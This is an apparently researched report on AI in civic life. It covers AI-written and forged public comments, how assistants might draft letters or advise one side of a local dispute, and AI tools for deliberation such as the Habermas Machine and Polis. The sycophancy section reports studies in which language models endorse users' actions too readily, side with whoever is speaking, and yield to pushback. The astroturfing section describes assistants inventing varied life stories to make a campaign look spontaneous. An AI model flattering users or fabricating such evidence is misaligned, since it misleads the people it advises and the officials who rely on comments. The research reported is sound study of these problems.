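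The regulator's staff contacted about 175 of the senders to ask whether they had written the emails. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical, the share of all senders who would deny writing the emails could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Associations of cities and counties later told California lawmakers that "many" people had denied sending the emails.

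It is also unclear what the AI did, because nobody has shown how the campaign used CiviClick's software for varying letters. The company's chief executive says it contacted more than half a million people, in which case a 4% response would account for all 20,000 emails. The board had other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Sierra Club supported the rules, but its *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) says that the extent of any impersonation is unknown.

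The evidence of forgery is better in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a newspaper found residents who had never sent the comments submitted in their names. Officials in North Carolina suspected similar forgery in emails supporting a gas pipeline. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake messages against renewable energy.

A rise in the number of comments doesn't prove that AI caused it. Marcum and Paine count an average of 279,000 published comments a year on US federal rules from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. But much of the second period was before ChatGPT, and the growth came mainly from a few controversial rules that attracted organised campaigns. Together with the Change.org result, this suggests that the danger comes more from organisers who can now disguise a mass mailing than from individuals who write more.

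### Where help ends and astroturfing begins

ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* treats the three problems in its title separately. If a union's 20,000 members each send the same postcard, those are mass comments. The mother's letter about the library is arguably computer-generated. Neither deceives anyone, but a falsely attributed comment does, even if it is a single letter sent in the name of a neighbour who never agreed to it.

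The number of messages is therefore a poor test of honesty, though it matters to the staff who have to read them. A rule based on volume, such as OpenAI's ban on "scaled campaign messaging", would restrict the honest union as well as the forger.

A much better test is whether a real person consented to sign, and the fake comments sent to the FCC failed it. But someone who ticks a box to win a gift card may not know that a letter will be sent in their name, so consent should cover the actual text and the office that will receive it.

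Asking people to disclose AI use would mostly burden the wrong people. If officials discount letters labelled as AI-assisted, a mother who needs help writing loses influence to a retired lawyer who doesn't. Forgers won't label their letters, and software can't reliably identify AI text. Kreps and Kriner wrote in 2023 that detectors could reach almost 90% accuracy. If a machine wrote 1,000 of 10,000 comments, a detector that was right 90% of the time would correctly flag 900 of them, but it would also flag 900 written by people. Knowing who organised and paid for a campaign is more useful to officials than knowing whether AI helped write the letters.

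An assistant that adds "as a single father" to make a letter more moving has invented evidence, even if the person who signs it agrees with the conclusion. This matters most when someone wants many letters that all differ. Officials can tell that identical form letters were organised, but if an assistant varies the wording and the life stories, they will think that people reached the same view independently. That variety is deceptive unless it comes from the people who sign.

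### Three requests

The mother's request is easy. The assistant should ask why the library branch matters to her and write the letter around her answer: "My son is nine and does his homework at the Elm Street branch because our flat is too noisy. If it closes, the nearest library is two buses away." It should include only statistics that she supplied or that it can support, and give her a Vietnamese translation so that she can check what she is signing. She doesn't have to mention the assistant, just as she wouldn't have to mention a cousin who helped.

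A neighbourhood group then asks for fifty varied letters against the closure. The assistant should first ask who will sign them. If the secretary is going to think of some names, the assistant should refuse. Even if fifty members are willing to sign, the assistant shouldn't make up a story for each of them. It could say, "I can write one letter for all fifty of you to sign. Or each member can tell me how they use the branch and what they'd do without it, and I'll turn that into a letter for them to check and send."

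If only 23 members answer, there should be only 23 letters. Some will sound alike, and the assistant should leave them that way. The secretary could invent all fifty sets of answers, and the assistant would have no way of knowing. Its question stops people who hadn't realised they were doing anything wrong, which may be most of those who ask, but the office that receives the letters has to catch determined liars.

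The third user tells an assistant with access to his email, "Object to every planning application within a mile of my house." He is a real person and has consented, but he has no view on next month's applications because he hasn't seen them. The assistant can watch the council's website, tell him when an application appears and draft an objection if he has one. It should submit the objection only after he has read and approved it. Reviewing each draft takes him a few minutes, which is enough to make him skip the applications he doesn't mind. It also protects him, since a false claim about a neighbour's extension would go out under his name.

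### What governments have done about it

California's new law draws nearly the same line. Both houses passed it without opposition in their final votes, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026). AI systems do not count as members of the public under the state's main laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking (text in GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may use AI, including autonomous agents, for their own dealings with government if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person took part.

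The man with the planning applications could therefore send an approved objection now and then, but probably not forty a week. The law doesn't define where ordinary participation stops, and some residents have always commented on everything. The section banning impersonation also sets no penalty of its own. It covers only impersonation done with AI, so some other law would have to cover copying and pasting stolen names.

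The law lets agencies use the detection tools that large AI companies must provide. The committee's analysis describes these as tools for images, audio and video, so they may be of little use on an email. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because an agency might decide that an inconvenient critic is a machine. To check whether a commenter is human, an agency would have to question people who are allowed to comment under an alias at local meetings.

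Identity checks involve the same trade-off. The air quality regulator is considering human verification for every comment. This would stop a script but not an organiser who has real people's details, and it may deter a tenant who wants to complain about a powerful landlord. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted by Planning Magazine, prefers light checks such as asking for a postcode. An automatic email asking the sender to confirm the comment would also cost little. In the air quality campaign, it would have reached all 20,000 supposed senders on the day their comments were submitted, instead of 175 of them later. It fails if the forger controls the email addresses, though thousands of new addresses would suggest forgery.

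Some fixes don't involve AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the US government's main site for public comments, could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public counter. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report raising one counter from 310 to over a million in a day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has now removed the question about how many people a comment represents.

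Agencies can also use AI to read comments that people wrote with AI. Software can group comments that make the same point, even in different words, so that staff read only a few from each group, plus any that fit no group. Corcoran (2023), in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, sees this as a powerful answer to mass campaigns but warns that it has its own risks. An obvious risk is that the software files the only comment about a mistake in the cost estimate under "opposes the rule", and nobody reads it. Staff can test for this by planting a few unusual comments and checking whether they reach a reader. ACUS asked in October 2026 for advice on how agencies should process comments, so federal practice may soon change.

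Sorting suits a regulator that has to answer arguments, but it doesn't tell an elected board how many residents care. Kreps and Kriner suggest opinion polls and more frequent town meetings. About 250 people gave up part of a Friday to join the air quality board's meeting before its vote, online or in person. That effort is still evidence that they care, but such meetings still favour people who have Fridays free. A board that also wants to hear from people who can't attend, such as a nurse on night shifts, will have to pay for a survey.

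## How should an assistant advise one side of a local dispute?

Suppose Nadia, who lives in an English town, tells an assistant, "The council is about to close our street to through traffic, all because of my neighbour Tom. He lied about accidents to get signatures, and he doesn't care that my dad has a carer twice a day. Help me stop it."

All of this may be true, but Tom may also have told the truth about the accidents and never have heard about the carer. If the barrier blocks only one end of the street, the carer could still drive in from the other. The assistant hears only Nadia's account and can check only parts of it. The council's drawings are public, as are police figures on collisions that injured someone, but there is no record of minor bumps or of what Tom said on people's doorsteps.

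Some local disputes involve more material that an assistant can check. A planned housing block comes with published drawings and often a traffic study. If a parent wants a novel removed from a school library, the assistant may be able to find the passage he objects to and read it in context.

In any of these disputes, the other side may be asking the same assistant for help. A solicitor generally can't act for both sides, but an assistant's conversations are normally separate, so it could help Tom with his speech to the council without any sign that it had also helped Nadia.

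### Taking the user's word for it

The best evidence on how models handle one-sided accounts comes from personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had blamed the writer, the models endorsed the writer's conduct 51% of the time.

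The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. After an approving reply, people were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants also rated the approving replies as better and were more inclined to come back for advice.

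The 10% figure is the most relevant to Nadia because her dispute is real, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from criticism.

The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. That omission would hurt Nadia even if she is right, because she would go into the council meeting unprepared for Tom's arguments.

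A related test, Cheng, Yu and colleagues' *ELEPHANT* (2026), comes closer to advising both sides. The researchers took conflicts in which the forum had cleared the writer, had a model retell each one from the other person's side, and asked models to judge both versions. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong.

### Do newer models do better?

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the two-sided test on four newer models in May 2026, using both the consumer apps and the developer interfaces. The table shows how often each model cleared both people of wrongdoing.

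| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

The older models were tested through the developer interface, where three of the four newer models did much better than the earlier average of 48%. But Nadia would use an app, where the improvement looks much smaller.

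Rankings also depend on the test. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had ten models write full replies to 20 real conflicts and then rate all the replies, including their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and a different Gemini model was among the most sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more reasons for the user's view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

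Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people wanted advice about their lives, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude often agreed that the absent person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Anthropic wrote training examples based on these failures, and Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the later Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 in Anthropic's audit of general sycophancy, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anthropic graded its own models in both cases, but the results suggest that companies can reduce sycophancy through training.

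None of these studies set out to test disputes about public decisions, where it may be correct to tell both people they've done nothing wrong. Tom wants a quieter street and Nadia wants her father's carer to arrive on time, and neither is at fault for that. An assistant can therefore write a strong letter for each of them, but it should give them both the same account of the facts. It shouldn't tell Nadia that Tom lied about the accidents and then tell Tom that his figures are sound.

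Nadia may insist that Tom lied. In Anthropic's data, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, twice the rate in conversations without pushback. The assistant should change its answer if she shows it a leaflet with a false figure, but not if she only repeats the accusation.

The assistant can still be warm. Yu and Rau also showed about 1,000 people scripted replies that ranged from critical to gushing, and people trusted neutral or mildly supportive ones most. The experiments that found people prefer approval offered only approval or disapproval, so the two findings are compatible. The assistant can tell Nadia that the closure sounds worrying for her father without agreeing that Tom doesn't care.

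### Three replies to Nadia

An assistant acting as Nadia's advocate would write her objection:

"Here's a draft. 'My father lives on this street and needs a carer every morning and evening. Please do not approve the barrier until you have shown how carers and ambulances will reach him.' I've left out the claim that Tom lied, because I can't tell whether he did and it would distract from your father's needs. Your argument is weaker if the street stays open at one end, so I suggest checking the drawings before you send this."

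The case for advocacy is that the council will also hear from Tom, so Nadia's letter doesn't have to be balanced. Without help, the neighbour who writes better has an advantage that has nothing to do with the street. The case is weaker when the reader will hear only one side, such as when someone complains to a neighbour's employer. The assistant can argue Nadia's case to the council without being sycophantic because it is frank with Nadia herself.

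A neutral informant would explain the procedure:

"For a permanent closure, the council has to publish a notice and allow at least 21 days for written objections. The notice gives the address and deadline for sending yours. You can ask the council for the drawings, the collision figures and any assessment of how the closure would affect disabled residents. You can also ask whether a committee will decide, when it meets and whether you can speak."

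This is the safest role, because the answer doesn't depend on who is right and Tom would get the same answer. It may also settle part of the dispute, since the drawings will show whether the carer can get in. But Nadia asked for help stopping the closure, and if she finds writing hard, she still has to write the objection alone.

A peacemaker would suggest that she talk to Tom:

"Tom may not know about the carer. You could say to him, 'I understand you want less traffic, but Dad's carers have to get through. Would you back a bollard they can unlock?' If he agrees, you could ask the council for it together."

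Tom and Nadia will still be neighbours after the council decides, and a bollard that unlocks might suit them both better than either result of the vote. But the assistant is guessing what Tom wants, and it has given Nadia a task she didn't ask for and may dread if he has already shouted at her.

### AI as a go-between

AI can also help while two people are arguing. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (Argyle et al., 2023) describes an early experiment that paired people who disagreed about gun control for an online chat. In randomly chosen pairs, an AI suggested three ways for one person to reword a message before sending it. That person could choose one, edit the message or send the original. Participants reported better conversations, but their views on gun control did not shift. That would suit Nadia, who could be more polite to Tom without giving up her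 objection. But the participants were strangers who had nothing to decide together and didn't have to see each other afterward.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) later extended the idea to small groups, whose members discussed controversial subjects while an AI system suggested messages. Suggestions that took account of the other group members kept the conversation positive even when opinions differed.

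Because a mediator hears both sides, it can propose a deal as well as reword messages. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball jersey. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The AI suggested a trade-off, such as an apology in exchange for removing a bad review, 38% of the times it could step in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers' messages became less angry, fearful or sad after the AI stepped in, but not after a human did.

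The evidence that the AI settled more disputes is weaker. People walked away without a deal in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Each group had 50 to 59 disputes, and reliably detecting an 11-point gap would take more than 300 per group. The buyer in every dispute was an AI model, and a professional mediator might have done better than the untrained people in the experiment.

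These mediators could also see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology, while Nadia's assistant has only her priorities to work from. If she and Tom agreed to use an assistant together, each could say what mattered most before it suggested anything. They should be free to reject its suggestions, since a mediator's job is to help people reach their own agreement.

### When calm helps the stronger side

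Critics of peacemaking can object that calming a dispute often helps whoever already holds power. Suppose a developer wants to replace a block of rented flats with a bigger one. The developer has lawyers and can wait, while the tenants' main leverage is the fuss they can make before the council votes. If an assistant persuades the tenants to try a friendly meeting first, the council may approve the plan while they are still arranging it.

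Some evidence suggests that models lean this way. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice on personal problems from an online community with advice from language models. The models told people what they deserved, but mostly suggested what to say in a conversation, while the community gave them a plan for leaving. The models also used phrases such as "understand his perspective", which almost never appeared in the community's advice. A model can therefore flatter people about their grievance and still discourage them from acting on it.

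Part of this caution is reasonable. The community treated the writer's account as settled, while the models left open whether it was accurate, in line with the research on sycophancy. In the tenants' case, the assistant should check the facts it can. For example, it can check the date of the council's vote, which doesn't depend on whose account is right, to see how much time is left for talking.

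Relying on evidence can also favour the stronger side, because that side usually has more documents. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) tested models on a dispute between a professor and a student who had both been hurt. When Claude and Qwen gave protective advice to only one of them, they gave it to whichever one had a medical report, even though the other had the worse injury. This is better than siding with the professor because of rank, but a developer can pay for a traffic study and the tenants probably can't. An assistant that reads the study should say who paid for it and ask the tenants what they have seen themselves.

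Peacemaking shouldn't delay anything that has a deadline. The tenants should send their objection first and talk to the developer afterwards, because they can withdraw an objection but may not be able to submit a late one. The assistant should also warn them not to start by saying what they would settle for. If they say they would accept help with moving costs, the developer will have little reason to offer them a flat in the new building.

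However, the assistant shouldn't assume that whoever complains is the weaker side. If homeowners oppose new flats on an empty site, the people with the least influence may be the future tenants, who don't live in the area yet and won't be at the meeting. The assistant can ask what happens to each side if the talks fail. Tenants who would lose their homes need help arguing their case more than help reaching a compromise, while homeowners who would lose a view can negotiate with less at risk.

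Tom and Nadia are closer to equals, so the assistant can combine the three roles. It should write the objection Nadia asked for, tell her to find the closing date, and mention the bollard in a sentence she can ignore. If Tom then asks for help with his speech, it should put as much work into his case for a quieter street. It should also tell him to expect a question about how carers and ambulances will get in. The assistant could predict that question from the drawings without knowing about Nadia's father.

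## Can AI help citizens deliberate and decide together?

Nadia and Tom could settle their argument about the barrier by talking. The secretary of a tenants' association has a harder task if she has comments from forty members and wants a proposal that most of them could accept. If she pastes the comments into an assistant, it has to decide how much weight to give each person's wishes. Researchers and governments call this sort of work deliberation, meaning organised discussion in which citizens weigh reasons before reaching a common view or a decision. They have built systems for it, but most do only part of the job, such as drafting a statement for a group, finding ideas that opposing camps share, or running the meeting.

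### The Habermas Machine

A team at Google DeepMind built a drafting system called the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will come to agree if they reason together under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

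The system mediates among five people. Each writes a short opinion, which the others don't see, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible statements for the group. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. The voting rule prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote and letting a less popular one win.

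The five people then rank the leading drafts themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner. One might say that it ignores 16-year-olds who pay tax. The system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the group ranks those too. People preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. The criticisms seem to matter, because revisions were less popular when they came from a version of the system that hadn't seen them.

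To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers gave 75 groups a sixth member who wrote statements for the other five. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group or whether they included the minority's view.

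People's opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points and one that splits four to one scores 60. After using the system, groups scored about 8 points higher on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups. Agreement did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. However, opinions seemed to converge similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the method may explain the change more than the AI does.

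Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change.

Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts before they discuss anything, but this one did not. Its members changed their minds about asylum with no new evidence except what other members happened to write. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants, so organisers need a separate system for that. The researchers also checked whether a slant in the AI's statements could explain the shifts and found no significant link, but the assembly was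 small enough that they could have missed a modest one.

### How Polis finds common ground

Polis is an open-source platform that can handle thousands of people, and its voting system doesn't need a language model. Anyone can submit a short statement, such as "Put a crossing outside the school", and the others vote on it. The software then estimates missing votes, places everyone on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, and looks for clusters to identify opinion groups. An early use of Polis informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-sharing.

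To find statements that all the groups like, Polis uses a score that the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains. For each group, it calculates

(agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. A statement on which nobody in a group has voted gets one half, and one with two votes, both in favour, gets three quarters instead of 100%.

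Suppose there are two groups, one of 300 people and one of 100, and everybody votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree, of 300 | Agree, of 100 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 290 | 10 | 75% | 291/302 × 11/102 ≈ 0.10 |
| Y | 210 | 70 | 70% | 211/302 × 71/102 ≈ 0.49 |

X would get more votes in a referendum, but Y scores almost five times as high because both groups like it. The formula therefore gives the smaller group something close to a veto. That stops the majority from overriding a minority's interests, but it can also protect a privilege. If the 100 people are landlords and X would require them to replace dangerous wiring, a rule that three quarters of people want ends up near the bottom of the list.

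The score also depends on where the software draws the line between groups, as the Computational Democracy Project itself warns. If it had made two groups of 200 instead, with the opponents of each statement evenly divided between them, X would have scored 0.56 and Y would still have scored 0.49, reversing their order without anyone changing their vote. Adding groups also lowers the scores. A statement with 70% support in each of four groups of 100 scores only 0.23, so comparing scores from different conversations makes little sense. Remesh, a similar platform, avoids this second problem by using the approval rate in the least favourable group.

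### A million votes in Bowling Green

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, has about 150,000 people and expects more than 230,000 by 2050. In February and March 2025 it used Polis to ask residents what they wanted the area to become. According to County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*, 7,890 residents contributed 3,940 ideas and voted more than a million times. The county's public meetings usually attract fewer than 200 people. Volunteers looked for participants in soup kitchens, rural diners and the queue for driving licences, and brought iPads to areas with less access to technology.

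PBS reported that about 10% of Bowling Green's residents took part, but the plan is for the whole county, where participants made up about 5% of residents. They chose to take part, so they may not be typical. The average participant voted about 130 times, and so saw only around 3% of the ideas.

Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on the Gemini model, then turned the results into a report. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* explains that the tool grouped the ideas by theme, picked out the prominent ones and measured how much people agreed on each. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that the tool saved the county an average of 28 work days. That figure comes from a survey of local leaders by Jigsaw, which has an interest in showing that its tool works.

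The results modestly affected what the county did. Over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive, according to the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* The county had already held many planning sessions about the riverfront, but the votes encouraged it to go ahead, and because of the feedback it is now looking into building an amphitheatre there.

Eight groups of volunteers combined the public's votes with their own ideas, and Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presented the resulting nine priorities in April. These include childcare, housing and transport for workers, and a shared branding campaign. Because the volunteers combined the two sources, it is hard to know how much residents' votes influenced the list. The decisions with legal force come later. The City-County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reported that staff and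 volunteers were still drafting goals, which would eventually lead to a land-use policy.

Local leaders were pleased by how much residents agreed, but Polis makes agreement easy because people vote on each idea separately. Someone can approve an amphitheatre, wider roads and more parks without saying which to build first or whether to pay higher taxes for them. The land-use policy will be a better test of agreement because it has to determine where 80,000 more people will live.

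### Three rounds in California

California's digital democracy programme, Engaged California, began in 2025 with survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, the state invited more than 3,000 people, who left over 2,500 comments. The comments led to 19 possible actions, and participants picked five priorities, including burying power lines and improving the water supply for firefighters.

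The state lists many things that governments have done in response, but the list doesn't show that the participants caused them. It includes clearing the debris in six months, work that must have been well under way while people were still commenting. Burying power lines is an obvious idea after a wildfire. The survivors may have led officials to prioritize some of these projects, but nobody has published a comparison of what officials planned before and after the survivors commented.

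Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, praises the programme for its civil discussion and for linking recommendations to what people wrote. But Weinberg thinks a short exchange of written comments generally can't settle difficult trade-offs, and wants the state to recruit more representative groups and show participants how it used their input. Weinberg is a friendly critic, because Weinberg's institute, Carnegie California, is helping the state develop the programme.

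The second round shows what can happen when a government asks for ideas without planning how to handle them. Nearly 1,500 state employees suggested more than 2,600 ways to improve the government. In *Turning Engaged California ideas into future state projects*, Thai, Vang and Yan, who are also state employees, found that the state had no shared way to review the suggestions, and they designed one. The first project to use it will update documents for an office that serves small businesses and disabled veterans.

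The third round, in 2026, was about AI and was open to every Californian. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part in surveys and live discussions. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), holding AI companies accountable for harm was among the ideas with the most support. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* reports that an executive order tells state departments to use the findings "to the extent practicable". This is a stronger promise than most consultations make, but the wording makes it easy for departments to do nothing. The report came out only in October, so it is too early to expect it to have changed a decision.

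### Meetings with an automated moderator

Polis users vote on one another's ideas but don't talk. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Organisers survey participants before and after. Moderators are a large part of the cost, so Stanford University built a platform that doesn't need them.

Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe how the platform puts people in video groups of ideally 8 to 15, manages the queue of speakers, nudges quiet members to talk and moves the group through its agenda. James Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, says in Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* that each person can speak for only 45 seconds at a time. In a group of ten, that allows everyone about eight turns an hour. Much of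 this is closer to strict timekeeping than to what a chatbot does, which may be an advantage because timekeeping doesn't introduce opinions about the subject.

The polls change people's minds, though not always towards agreement. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studied two large online polls with 6,342 and 1,529 participants across 32 countries. It ranked participants by opinion, for example from the strongest supporter of a proposal to its strongest opponent, and measured how much the order changed. On 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second, the order changed more among people who had deliberated than in a control group that only answered the surveys. The control groups' opinions consistently moved closer together, while those of the people who deliberated sometimes moved closer and sometimes further apart.

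If people who never discussed anything also converge, a narrower spread of opinion is poor evidence that a discussion was any good. This matters for the Habermas Machine because Tessler and colleagues, who built it, count convergence as a success. The objection doesn't undermine their result, since their comparison group did not converge. But a city that surveys its residents only before and after a discussion could easily credit the discussion with a convergence that might have happened without it.

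Some of these polls have been about AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes one for Meta that asked people in four countries whether chatbots should seem human or remember past conversations. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* gathered 202 Americans, plus 52 people from Colorado, to discuss that state's AI law. With only 52 people, the margin of error for Colorado is about 14 percentage points. Polls like these are only advisory, and it's hard to trace any decision by a company or legislature to these two.

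In Washington, DC, another Stanford team tried a system that residents used to discuss AI in education. Its language model drafts a consensus statement and the questions for the next round, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). Writing the questions gives the model much more influence than keeping time, because a group that is asked how schools should use AI may never discuss whether they should use it at all.

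### Can more people deliberate?

An assembly held without such technology shows why organisers want help. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, and approved 35 recommendations. Together they spent more than 1,000 hours on the work, about 25 each, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Giving everyone in a large county that experience would be too expensive.

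The political theorist Hélène Landemore hopes that AI could take over two jobs that become unmanageable in a large online deliberation: organising the participants and drawing together what they contribute (summarised in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*). So far, separate cases support each part of this hope. Stanford's platform organises conversations without human moderators, and Sensemaker summarised thousands of ideas within minutes. But the thousands of people in Bowling Green were voting rather than deliberating, and the Habermas Machine has been tested only on groups of about five.

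Some critics doubt that public participation works better at a larger scale. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed ten projects that OpenAI had funded to design ways for the public to influence AI. They found that the projects shared unstated assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A small group that meets every month and knows its councillors may well achieve more than a million people clicking responses online would.

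People's time is also limited. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that existing systems speed up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. That would save time, but Lazar and Cuéllar's objection to handing such work to AI applies here. A tenant whose representative has agreed to a rent increase has not heard the reasons for it and is unlikely to feel bound by the result.

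### Whose views disappear?

A summary of 4,000 ideas has to leave most of them out, and unusual ideas are easier to lose than popular ones. There is some evidence that the Habermas Machine doesn't neglect minorities. On questions where the group disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, which were written after its members had a chance to object. But the researchers measured only how far a statement leaned to each side, so a statement could lean the right way and still omit the reason a member cared about most.

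Polis protects minorities only if the software recognises them as a group. Suppose 20 of the 300 people in the larger group use wheelchairs, and they alone oppose a plan for cobbled streets. The plan would still score 0.92, so an organiser who looked only at the highest scores would think everyone supported it.

Moderation removes some ideas before anyone votes on them. *BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025) reported eight days before voting closed that residents had submitted about 5,500 statements and that nearly 3,500 remained after moderation, mostly to remove repetition. Moderation is necessary because people don't want to vote on dozens of versions of "fix the traffic". But a moderator in a hurry could treat "fix the traffic outside the mosque on Fridays" as another version of that statement, when it is a different request. Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing the rejected statements with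 the reason for each decision.

Whoever sets the question has more influence over a deliberation than whoever writes the summary. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, a language model proposed the questions and the researchers vetted them. Polis users write their own statements, but Warren County chose to ask what the area could be in 2050, which invites ideas about amphitheatres more than complaints about this year's budget. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's training data, goal and way of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The two formulas for scoring statements are a small example, because choosing between them is a political decision, though it looks technical. California's wildfire survivors had some say in the agenda, since they rated ten topics before the discussion began. Letting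 participants add their own topics would give them more say.

### Agreement without discussion

People who used the Habermas Machine wrote to it instead of speaking to one another, and it generated replies on behalf of the group. The political theorist Volpe thinks that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason together freely. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also summarises this argument. Volpe adds that Habermas himself did not say that deliberation should aim at consensus. Other critics worry that such tools depoliticise decisions by treating conflicts between people's interests as problems for software to solve.

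*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), written by the system's designers, defines "common ground" as things that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe them. A group statement can therefore record that members disagree and why, and can be a starting point for negotiation. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the system must hide conflict, but the system still selects statements by how much people will like them. A vague sentence that offends nobody can beat a clear one that two members reject, so organisers should ask what a statement would commit the group to do.

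Tessler and colleagues can't fully answer the complaint that their method leaves out conversation, and they concede that it may lose the relationships people build when they meet. For tenants who share a staircase, those relationships may matter more than the wording of a proposal. The tenants could still use the system before a meeting to learn where they disagree.

### Would people take part?

In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested whether the use of AI puts people off deliberation. They showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each person saw three tasks that a human would do and three that AI would do, chosen at random from a list of twelve. People were slightly less willing to take part when AI would do the task (by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations), and they rated the quality of the deliberation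 slightly lower (by 0.29 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations).

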